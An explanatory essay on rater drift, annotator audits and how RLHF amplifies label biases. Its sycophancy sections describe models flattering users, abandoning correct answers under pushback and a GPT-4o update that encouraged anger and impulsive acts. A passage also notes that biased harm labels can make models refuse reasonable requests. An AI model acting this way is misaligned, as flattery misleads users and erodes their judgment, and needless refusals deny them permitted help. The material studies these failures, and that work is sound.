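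Reviewer B scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A on interviews from the same batches. Moving half of the scoring from A to B would therefore lower the average by about 0.4 standard deviations, even if the agent hadn't changed.

Something close to this happened. From May 9 to August 10, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After correcting for the reviewers, Zhang and Esposito estimated that the agent had improved by 0.48 and that reviewer B's arrival had hidden 0.34 of that improvement. (B scored 43% of the August 10 batch, and 43% of 0.79 is 0.34.) Over the whole period, the raw scores showed almost no trend, while the corrected scores rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month.

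The correction was possible because reviewer A stayed. If A had left when B arrived, no one could have told from the scores whether B was stricter or the agent had become worse. The correction also assumes that A and B received similar interviews, since they scored different recordings from each batch.

How strict reviewer B was compared with A varied by area. B scored 1.40 standard deviations below A on delays but only 0.13 below on conversation structure, and they largely agreed about whether the video froze. Reviewers seem to differ most when judging matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long. B was more lenient than A on critical failures, flagging them in 2.0% of interviews compared with A's 5.0%. Adding 0.79 to all of B's scores would have left errors in the individual areas, which might have led engineers to work on the wrong problem.

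The gap also varied more than chance would explain, from 0.53 to 0.90 across the nine batches that both reviewers scored. Zhang and Esposito therefore checked the trend using reviewer A's scores alone, and it was slightly steeper, at 0.12 standard deviations a month. But this check can't rule out that A became more lenient, or that both reviewers did. Re-scoring some of the March recordings in August would have tested this directly.

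Applicants' support tickets, which reviewers had no part in, provide some evidence that the agent did improve. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. The absolute number of interview tickets did not fall, but the number of interviews roughly doubled between May and September.

The authors have ties to the company. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to the company's page for *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026). Esposito and Zhang wrote *No Last Mile* with micro1's founder and another researcher. These ties call for more caution about the agent's improvement than about the gap between the reviewers, which doesn't make the company look good.

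### Rating inflation in online markets

Standards can also change across a whole community. In *Reputation Inflation*, the economists Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden found that average public ratings in several online markets had risen over the years. In one large freelance market, greater satisfaction explained only part of the rise. Employers' private ratings of the same freelancers did not rise in the same way, which suggests employers had become more reluctant to criticize people publicly.

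The process reinforces itself. If most freelancers have nearly five stars, a four-star rating can lose someone work, so an employer who was fairly satisfied gives five. That raises the average further and makes the next four-star rating more damaging. Eventually the scores no longer separate good freelancers from adequate ones, and comparing a new freelancer's score with a score from ten years ago is misleading.

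Preference labels can't inflate like this, because choosing one response means rejecting the other. Star ratings of chatbot answers could, but annotators have less reason to be lenient than clients rating freelancers, whose income can suffer from a low rating. Annotators are more likely to become stricter, since an answer that impressed people in 2023 may seem ordinary to someone who uses a better chatbot every day. A developer that combines star ratings from different years should check whether raters' standards changed before treating a 4 from each year as equal.

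### Harm labels as harmful answers become rarer

People may also widen a category when examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became rarer, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. They did this even when warned about the effect or paid to be consistent. Similar changes occurred when people judged whether faces were threatening and whether research proposals were unethical.

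If annotators behave the same way, harm labels will understate how much a model has improved. Suppose an old model gives 100 harmful answers and 50 borderline ones out of 1,000, and annotators flag only the harmful ones. A new model gives 10 harmful answers and 50 borderline ones out of 1,000. Because annotators now see less harm, they also flag 30 of the borderline answers. The reported harm rate falls from 10% to 4%, but under the original standard it would have fallen to 1%.

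Training on the new labels would also teach the model to avoid borderline answers that annotators used to accept. Users might find that it refuses reasonable requests more often, while the developer would see only that harmful answers were still appearing.

Developers sometimes have good reason to widen a category. Once a model has stopped giving dangerous instructions, for example, they may want annotators to look for subtler problems. But they should make that decision explicitly and write it into the guidelines, as with any other change to the labels. Otherwise nobody will know which standard applied to which data.

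One precaution is to keep some older items in the sample. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) did this in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of how often researchers overuse the phrase "rather than". Two annotators marked 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. The second half of the sample focused on papers from 2026, but the researchers took 100 of its 500 items from 2019, citing the finding by Levari and colleagues.

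A developer could similarly mix harmful answers from older models into each batch to keep the share of harmful answers about the same. But annotators would then have to read more disturbing material than the new model produces.

### Declines within a single session

A rater's accuracy can change in less than an hour. CIFAR-10H is a dataset of labels that people gave to small pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats and trucks. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) found nine CIFAR-10H annotators whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions. All nine had passed the dataset's attention checks. One annotator's accuracy dropped sharply about three fifths of the way through the session.

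These cases show that passing attention checks doesn't guarantee steady work, but they don't show that such declines are common. More than 2,500 people each labeled about 200 images for CIFAR-10H. With that many annotators and only about 100 images in each half, a few could seem to decline that much by chance.

Experts may have similar trouble. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity (the share of healthy patients correctly cleared) was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning.

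Fatigue is hard to identify from ratings alone. In *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)*, Wolfe, Moulder and Myford simulated several kinds of drift and tried to find the affected raters. Their method detected fatigue, or improvement through practice, more than half the time only when the effects were very large. So a developer who finds no sign of fatigue in a small sample can't rule it out.

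A developer can plan around a predictable decline. Mou and colleagues trained a system that either labeled each image itself or passed it to a simulated person whose accuracy followed a real annotator's. For the annotator with the sharp drop, taking time into account raised the combined accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from accounting for the usual pattern of decline, and feedback on the annotator's recent answers added little. For a project without such a system, shorter sessions may be easier.

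### Could stress change what annotators prefer?

Stress might change which answers an annotator prefers, whereas tiredness may only lead to more mistakes. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that annotators under sustained strain may start to favor responses that comfort the user immediately, agree without reservation and put off practical advice. The strain could come from poor working conditions or from reading many prompts about abuse or self-harm.

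The paper presents no direct evidence for this hypothesis. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and it is unclear how often people who compare chatbot answers work under similar conditions.

Even a modest effect could matter, because it would push many labels in the same direction. In one of the paper's illustrations, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the comforting response. A pair that would otherwise split evenly splits 53% to 47%, which gives the comforting response a score advantage of about 0.12. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't remove this bias.

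The paper makes five predictions. The most direct is that annotators will increasingly prefer unconditional reassurance as they spend longer with distressing material. The other four concern the trained models:

- Their comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest on neutral questions.
- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on those emotional prompts.
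- On such prompts, affected models should offer more reassurance for each piece of advice.
- When a prompt falls between a safety problem and a request for support, affected models should refuse less often.

The planned pilot would give 200 prompts to three versions of Tülu 3 8B, an open model, from successive stages of its training, and collect five responses to each. Software would then measure features such as how soon the reassurance begins. The pilot can only show whether these measurements are reliable and whether they change between stages. It can't show that stress caused a change, particularly since the new preference labels for Tülu 3 came from the AI model GPT-4o.

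Testing the main hypothesis requires either records of what individual annotators read and chose, which developers keep private, or a controlled experiment. For example, researchers could randomly assign annotators to an hour of distressing or neutral prompts and have everyone judge the same pairs before and after. The paper notes that such experiments would need ethical review. The hypothesis would be less convincing if annotators' choices stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions.

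### Measuring and limiting drift

**Anchor items** are the most direct way to measure a change in standards. The developer sets aside a group of items and has annotators re-rate them at intervals. Since the items stay the same, a change in their average rating must come from the raters or from chance. Unlike gold items, anchor items don't need a known right answer.

Exam boards use several versions of this method. In *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition* (2007), Wolfe, Myford and colleagues describe how experienced readers chose benchmark essays for an Advanced Placement exam and agreed on a score for each. Other readers then marked copies of these essays during regular marking. Each ordinary essay had only one reader, so only the benchmarks connected one reader's marks to another's. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*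 describes a statewide test for which raters re-scored the first year's answers so that researchers could adjust for differences between the two years' raters.

With more anchor items, an audit can detect smaller changes in an annotator's standards. Suppose an annotator's rating of the same item varies randomly by about half a point. With 50 anchor items rated twice, the average change has a standard error of 0.1 points, so the smallest drift that could be distinguished from chance is about 0.2 points. Combining ratings from 20 annotators would make it possible to detect a much smaller drift that they share.

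**Hidden repeats** show an annotator the same item again without saying so, and should come late enough that the annotator has probably forgotten the first answer. Some answers will change even without drift, since people are often inconsistent, including in preference data. The direction of the changes is more useful for detecting drift. Suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs twice and changes 20 answers. If 10 switch to the longer response and 10 to the shorter one, the annotator is probably just inconsistent. If 17 switch to the longer response, the annotator has probably come to like longer responses, since a split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in 400 times.

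*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an extreme example of inconsistency. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into passages and gave each passage one of seven labels, then repeated the work twice, with five weeks to ten months between attempts. The expert divided the texts in fairly similar places each time, but agreement on the labels was low, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29. Unfamiliarity with the labels can't explain this, because the expert had invented them. Shvets suggests that labels that are too stable could be a sign that a supposed human annotator is using an AI model, but the study had only one expert, so it is too early to accuse anyone on that basis.

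**Overlap in every batch** lets a project separate differences between raters from differences between items. Zhang and Esposito recommend giving part of each batch to two raters and having at least one rater work on every batch. If 10% of items go to a second rater, the project pays for 10% more ratings. They also recommend treating each new version of an AI judge as a new rater. Comparing versions is usually easier than comparing people, because a developer can run the old and new versions on the same thousand items in an afternoon.

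Anchor items and overlap work best together. Raters who all become stricter at the same rate will still agree with each other, so overlap alone won't reveal the change:

| Cause of a lower average | Scores on anchor items | Gap between raters on shared items |
|---|---|---|
| The new items are worse | No change | No change |
| One rater became stricter | That rater's scores fall | Changes |
| A stricter rater joined | No change for existing raters | No change between existing raters, but the new rater scores lower |
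| Everyone became stricter | All raters' scores fall | No change |

**Random item order** limits the damage from drift that nobody has measured. If annotators score an old model's answers in the morning and a new model's in the afternoon, fatigue will look like a difference between the models. Mixing the answers spreads the effect of fatigue over both. Random order can't help if the new answers didn't exist when annotators rated the old ones. In that case, the developer has to ask annotators to rate some of the old answers again alongside the new ones.

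## How training a model amplifies rating errors

Language models adapt to ratings much more than people do. A Slashdot commenter could ignore a low score, but RLHF keeps adjusting a model toward answers that score well. A rating bias that barely changes a comment's score can therefore greatly change a trained model's behavior.

### What ratings do to contributors

Lampe and Johnston (2005), in *Follow the (Slash) dot*, studied 11,079 people who opened Slashdot accounts in late 2004. Only 16% posted a comment in the five weeks covered, and 55% of those posted just one. Among newcomers who did post again, the wait depended on how moderators had treated the first comment:

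| First comment | Median wait before the second |
|---|---|
| Marked down | 50 minutes |
| Marked up | 4.2 hours |
| Not rated | 9.8 hours |

Newcomers who were marked down may have wanted to redeem themselves, or they may have been people who often post inflammatory comments. Once the researchers controlled for how much people used the site, the rating on a newcomer's first comment did not reliably predict whether they would post a second.

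Newcomers who started with a low score tended to do better next time, and those who started with a high score tended to do worse. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.17. Lampe and Johnston suspect that first scores were partly luck, so second scores fell closer to the average. This could explain the low scorers' improvement without any learning.

In a later study of four news sites, *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior* (2014), Justin Cheng and two colleagues reduced this problem by comparing authors whose comments were of similar quality but had received different votes. Authors whose comments were rated poorly went on to write more, and their later comments were worse. They also voted other people down more often. Authors whose comments were rated well did not improve.

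Economic theory gives more reason for hope about moderation. Chen, Xu and Whinston (2009), in *Moderated Online Communities and User-Generated Content*, modeled authors who want readers but would rather not put in the effort to attract them. If moderators promptly check enough comments, these authors do better by making an effort. But if moderators watch authors with low reputations more closely, some authors build a good reputation and then exploit it. The paper has no data on real authors, and the 2014 results suggest that people learn less from votes than the theory assumes.

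### From a slight preference to a strong habit

A newcomer to Slashdot might have received one or two ratings, and had reasons to post besides earning them. RLHF trains a model only to maximize the reward model's score, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

If training finds the best possible balance between the score and the penalty, the result is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

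Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives response $y$, and $\pi(y)$ is the probability after training. The reward is $r(y)$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The exponential comes from the form of the penalty, which is $\beta$ times the average logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied each response's probability. At the best balance of reward and penalty, shifting a little probability from one response to another gains nothing, so the reward minus $\beta$ times that logarithm must be the same for every response. The factor must therefore be proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

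Suppose annotators compare two equally good answers and choose the longer one 55% of the time. The Bradley–Terry formula turns this into a reward gap of 0.20. If the starting model gave either answer equally often, the trained model's behavior depends on the penalty:

| β | How often the model gives the longer answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

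With β = 1, the model only reproduces the annotators' split. With β = 0.1, it gives the longer answer 88% of the time, although the annotators chose the shorter one nearly half the time.

Training amplifies good judgment in the same way. If annotators choose a correct answer over an incorrect one 70% of the time, a model trained with β = 0.1 will give the correct answer more than 99.9% of the time. A developer who raises β to 1 to suppress the bias toward length would also lose this benefit, since the model would give the correct answer only 70% of the time.

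The bias does most harm when annotators can hardly tell which answer is better. Suppose they choose a correct answer over an equally long incorrect one only 52.5% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.10. If the incorrect answer is longer, it gains 0.20 for length and loses 0.10 for accuracy, so it gets the higher reward. A model that gave each answer half the time before training would then give the incorrect one 73% of the time afterward.

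The effect also depends on the starting model. If that model gave the longer answer only 1% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would raise the rate to 7%, not 88%. Real training algorithms only approximate the formula, so these percentages show the direction and rough size of the effect but don't predict how any particular model will behave.

### Do annotators favor agreement?

The most studied example of this amplification is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct them. Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always sycophantic.

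In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's early preference data in terms of 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They estimated how each feature affected annotators' choices when the others stayed the same. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, though annotators also favored truthful responses. No single feature changed the chance that annotators would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. But if annotators preferred one of two responses 56% of the time, training with β = 0.1 could take a model from choosing each equally often to choosing the preferred one 92% of the time.

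Newer evidence suggests a weaker and patchier preference. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, used an AI grader to measure how far responses in three datasets agreed with the user:

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equal | Preferred response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
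| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The difference was often largest when the user's claim was valid, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues doubt that annotators generally teach models to flatter. Still, excluding ties, the preferred response was the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets. A model trained on such data could learn that agreement is rewarded, even if the annotators mostly had good reasons for rewarding it.

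The datasets also differed sharply when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable response 23.4 points more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and in Community Alignment raters preferred the less agreeable response 2.3 points more often. Arena's voters judge replies to their own questions, which may explain part of the difference.

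An experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. The researchers had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, which was sycophantic for some participants. Those participants rated the responses about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use the chatbot again, but they also became more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends. If their thumbs-up ratings had been used for training, they would have rewarded the chatbot for making their judgment worse.

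### When training increases sycophancy

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses the amplification formula to work out when training makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs. For a given prompt, agreement increases if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among responses that agree with the user than among those that correct the user. When training is weak, this nearly amounts to the agreeing responses having a higher average reward.

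When training is strong, a few high-scoring responses can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting response has a reward of 1, while one in ten agreeing responses has a reward of 2 and the rest have a reward of 0. The starting model agrees half the time. Training with β = 1 lowers that to 38%, because agreeing responses score worse on average. Stronger training, with β = 0.2, raises it to 94%, because the model mostly gives the agreeing responses that score 2. A developer who tested only the model trained with β = 1 would miss that stronger training increases agreement.

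Agreeing responses can also win most comparisons without earning a higher average reward, because one-sided results affect rewards more than close ones. Suppose annotators choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous. Agreeing responses win 54% of all comparisons, but correcting responses get a slightly higher average reward.

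Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses averaged a higher reward on roughly 30–40% of questions.

To see how this affected behavior, they had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favored agreement and less sycophantic on the rest. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy rose and others fell as they optimized harder against Anthropic's reward model.

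Training before the preference stage also contributes to the problem. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 training histories, including versions from before any preference training. They gave each model a verdict on a moral question as though it were the model's own, then had the user disagree. Most models were already changing their verdicts before the final stages of training. In OLMo-3 7B, the extra chance of a reversal when the user disagreed rose from 24 to 59 percentage points soon after the developers added data containing instructions.

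Later training could raise or lower how much a model yielded, with a median change of 11 points, but it largely determined which questions the model yielded on. This is compatible with the formula, in which training changes how often a model does things it already does sometimes, but it is evidence against blaming annotators for all sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

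OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

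A simplified example shows how a new signal could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores a response that corrects the user 0.3 points above one that agrees, while the signal from users' clicks scores the agreeing response 0.5 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and clicks have the rest, the correcting response leads by 0.14. A model that initially chose each response half the time and was trained with β = 0.1 would then correct the user 80% of the time. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the agreeing response leads by 0.02 and the model corrects the user 45% of the time.

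OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on similar feedback. The company had tried the update on a small number of users, whose clicks, choices and usage suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was "slightly off", but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release and went with the users' feedback. When users share a bias that affects training, the same bias will make the model look good in a user trial.

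OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

Other developers have since made some progress. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations in which people asked it for personal guidance, with rates of 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Anthropic reported that after it added training data about relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often on that subject as Opus 4.6, and improved on other subjects too.

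Sycophancy remains a problem. In November 2026, BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* reported on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users objected. In the Russian magazine TechInsider, Vladimir Gubailovsky describes a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but sycophancy was one of three that had grown worse.

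### AI judges as raters

Slashdot's busiest unpaid moderator made about 0.06% of all moderations, whereas a single AI model can label an entire preference dataset, which could mean millions of labels. Running the same model again doesn't provide an independent check, because it will tend to make the same mistakes.

Using several different models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger, more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

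Some biases in a judge affect training more than others. The trained model picks up a judge's preferences about length, tone and agreement because it can control those features of its answers. A preference for whichever response comes second does little lasting damage if the developer randomizes the order, since the model can't control where its answer will appear.

A judge's instructions can introduce such a preference. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with rubrics that emphasized these values and with matching rubrics that suppressed them. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasizing rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The effect is modest, given that the researchers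 selected values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

Even without further training, putting a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. A developer could therefore remove every bias from its labels and still see sycophancy increase after adding a memory feature.

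Mixing human and AI labels dilutes each group's errors but doesn't remove them. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 52% of the time and an AI judge does so 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, a model that initially gave both answers equally often would give the longer one 69% of the time after training on the human labels alone. If half of the labels came from the judge, the combined labels would favor the longer answer 56% of the time, and the trained model would give it 92% of the time.

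A mixture can still be better overall if each kind of rater handles the items it judges well. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a system to decide which pairs should go to people and which to an AI model. Reward models trained on this mixture did better than those trained on only human or only AI labels. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

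AI judges are also easier to test and correct than a crowd of annotators. A developer can measure a judge's bias by running it on thousands of altered responses, and correcting the judge then affects every label it produces. Concentrating influence in one judge is most dangerous when nobody runs these tests.

### Ways to limit the amplification

**Better reward models** make fewer mistakes on responses unlike any that annotators saw. A reward model can misjudge such responses, and training may then push the language model toward them. But Shapira and colleagues show that a reward model will reproduce annotators' bias even if it predicts their choices perfectly. In the example about length, the reward gap of 0.20 accurately measured what annotators chose.

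Fresh comparisons help when people's preferences change with the model's behavior. Annotators who liked slightly longer answers may object once every answer is two pages long, and new labels would record this. But if their preference stays the same, another round of training can make the problem worse. In the example with β = 0.1, using the first round's model as the starting point for the second would raise the share of longer answers from 88% to 98%. Measuring the penalty from the original model in each round would keep it at 88%.

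**Verifiable rewards** don't depend on annotators' tastes because they check the answer directly, for instance by running a program's tests. A model gains nothing by agreeing with a user's wrong solution if the tests fail, but a wrong program can still pass weak tests. Most advice about relationships or spirituality can't be checked this way, and Anthropic found the highest rates of sycophancy in those areas.

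**A penalty for agreement** targets the bias itself. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest amount that keeps training from increasing agreement. If every agreeing response scored 0.20 above every correcting one, that amount would be 0.20. They did not train a model this way, but they cite a 2024 study in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when researchers used the reward to choose among finished answers.

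The penalty requires software that can recognize both a false belief and a response that endorses it. People often imply their beliefs, and a response can endorse a belief by not objecting to it. During training, the model may learn to agree in ways the software doesn't catch. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the opposite mistake, that a model that has learned to resist users may keep its answer even when a user gives it a good reason to change it.

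## Auditing annotators

Training can turn a slight bias in the labels into a strong habit, so it pays to find bad labels before training starts. Most projects do this by checking the people who produced them. But an annotator's labels can look odd because the annotator clicked without reading, misunderstood the instructions, or judged carefully and disagreed with everyone else. The usual checks differ in which of these people they find:

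| Check | What it detects | What it misses | How raters can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Clicking without reading | Bias on items with no agreed answer | Spot the tests and try hard only on those |
| Agreement with peers | Labels unlike everyone else's | A bias the whole group shares | Guess the popular answer |
| Expert re-review | Mistakes that annotators share | The experts' own biases | Learn what the experts like |
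| Hidden repeats | Random or unstable answers | A consistent bias | Follow a simple rule, such as choosing the longer response |
| Written reasons | Misunderstood instructions | Reasons invented after the choice | Have a chatbot write them |
| Peer prediction (a payment rule) | Answers unrelated to the item | A bias the whole group shares | Agree on an easy cue |

### Gold items

A gold item has an answer that the project fixed in advance, and it is mixed in with ordinary items so that annotators don't know it is a test. The simplest kind tells the annotator which label to choose. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), participants labeled posts about well-being in bundles of 30, each including three items of this kind. If a participant failed two of the three, the researchers discarded that participant's labels for the bundle.

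This instruction catches people who don't read it, but a chatbot can follow it as easily as a person can. So the researchers also prohibited AI use, blocked known AI browser agents and flagged participants who selected or copied text. They acknowledged that no precautions could completely rule out AI use.

Meta's Community Alignment project used gold items that looked more like real work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. In one, the user asked for an essay for a school science project. One response was an essay, and the others covered a cruise booking, a recipe and a joke. The project removed anyone who failed two or more of these tests.

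Each annotator had to complete ten training tasks. Those who did only these saw about one attention test on average, so few of them could have failed two. The project also required each group of 500 annotators to pass 85% of its tests before moving on to the main work. Someone choosing at random among four responses passes a quarter of the time, so a group in which one person in five was guessing would still reach 85% if everyone else always passed.

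Over the project, Meta removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several different checks. The final dataset has labels from 3,603 people.

Gold items work less well for preference data than for questions with right answers. An annotator who notices that a response is a joke instead of the requested essay may still not check whether an essay's facts are correct. On harder pairs, careful annotators disagree, so there may be no correct answer to test them against. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) identifies this variety of preferences as a main obstacle to monitoring annotators, and proposes using a reward model to choose the gold items. This takes little effort, but if the reward model gives higher scores to long answers, annotators who don't prefer long answers could fail the check.

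A developer can make harder gold items by adding an error, such as a dead link or a wrong date, to a copy of a good response. Choosing between the original and the copy has a clear right answer and tests whether annotators check what they read. Anthropic noticed in 2022 that its crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work.

### Stack Exchange's review audits

The longest public record of gold items comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Experienced users review queues of new posts and suggested edits, and some used to approve everything, so other users called them "robo-reviewers". Stack Exchange responded by slipping posts with known outcomes into the queues on nine of its sites.

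The software picks these audits automatically. For most queues, it uses deleted posts that users had flagged as very poor, or posts with many up-votes and no down-votes. For the queue of suggested edits, it inserts random words into a post to make an edit that looks plausible at a glance but is nonsense. Reviewers learn immediately whether they passed. Those who fail once usually get only some advice, but those who fail several audits in a short time can be suspended for a few days or longer.

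Moderators thought the audits had reformed many people who used to approve everything, but Stack Exchange has not published a comparison that would measure the effect.

Reviewers complained that many audits were easy to spot. Some recognized the fake edits by their nonsense phrases, and anyone could click through to the original post and see that it was old. Stack Exchange answered that a reviewer who investigates a post that far is already paying attention. This is reasonable if the goal is to catch reviewers who never look, but less reassuring about those who look just long enough to rule out an audit. The site asks users to report anyone who reviews badly but passes every audit.

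The more serious complaint was that some audits had the wrong answer. Visitors sometimes vote up a post that breaks the site's rules, and the software then treats it as good. Disguising the audits also caused errors. The software hides a post's votes and author, so a careful reviewer may mistake a popular old answer for a newcomer's copy of it and reject it.

Some people failed audits because they were careful. One opened the "Close" menu to see why others wanted a question closed, and the software counted this as a vote to close it. Another failed for choosing "no action needed" after clicking through to the full discussion and seeing that the answer was already gone.

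Reviewers began asking in 2012 for a button to dispute a failed audit. Stack Exchange instead tells them to post on the site's discussion forum, where other users can vote on the disputed post and moderators can shorten or lift a suspension. In July 2020, Stack Exchange renamed "review bans" as "review suspensions" and made the notices harder to miss. Until then, users often never saw the explanation for their suspension.

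In the most popular reply to that announcement, a user asked for a direct link to appeal. A staff member preferred the forum because moderators already had enough work. Another user pointed out that by the time a suspension arrived, it was hard to find the earlier failures that had contributed to it. Several users said they had stopped reviewing. For a site that depends on volunteers, losing careful reviewers could do more harm than keeping a few careless ones.

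One user suggested letting people dispute only the audits that no person had checked. Someone would then discard or confirm each disputed audit, so there would be fewer disputes as the audits improved. An AI developer could handle annotators' objections to gold items the same way.

### Choosing a pass mark

Some careful annotators will fail a check on gold items by chance, even when the answer key is correct. Suppose a project has 1,000 annotators, and 5% of them guess between two answers. The other 950 are careful and get 90% of gold items right. If the project fails anyone who gets fewer than 7 of 10 gold items right, it catches about 41 of the 50 guessers but also fails about 12 careful annotators.

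| Gold items per person | Pass mark | Guessers who fail | Careful people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 41 | 12 |
| 10 | 8 | 47 | 67 |
| 20 | 15 | 49 | 11 |
| 10, one with the wrong answer | 7 | 41 | 46 |

Raising the pass mark to 8 catches six more guessers but also fails 55 more careful people. Doubling the number of items is much better, because it catches nearly all the guessers without failing any additional careful people. If the answer key is wrong on just one of the ten items, as in the last row, the test fails more careful people than guessers, which explains why Stack Exchange's reviewers were so annoyed.

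The results also depend on how common guessing is. If only 1% of annotators guessed, most of those who failed the first test would be careful annotators (13, compared with 8 guessers).

A second test helps with this. If the project gives ten new items to everyone who fails the first ten and removes only those who fail both times, it catches about 34 guessers and probably removes no careful people. This takes about 10,500 gold judgments, compared with 20,000 for giving everyone 20 items.

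Annotators who are careless only some of the time are harder to catch. One who guesses on half the items and judges the rest carefully would get 70% of gold items right. About 65% of such annotators would pass the ten-item test, and 42% would pass the longer one.

### Comparing annotators with peers and experts

A project can avoid having to choose right answers by comparing annotators with each other. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) describes a typical filter. Of the more than 500 workers who passed earlier checks, the researchers kept only those whose ratings overlapped enough, on average, with other workers' ratings. But the dataset was meant for studying why people disagree, and the filter removed the people who disagreed most.

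A single disagreement is weak evidence of who is at fault. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels with three annotators per post, points out that a 2–1 split might mean that one person has a different threshold for offensiveness or misread the post. The pattern over many items is more informative, and models such as Dawid–Skene use it. But any score based on agreement becomes circular if enough raters make the same mistake.

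Agreement also depends on which items an annotator gets. For its 2022 project, Anthropic had crowdworkers review each other's conversations with the company's models. Reviewers rated each choice the original worker had made between two responses, and the quality of the whole conversation. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, agreement between worker and reviewer was a poor guide to quality. Workers who discussed difficult subjects faced harder choices and so got lower agreement scores, which they could have raised by asking easier questions.

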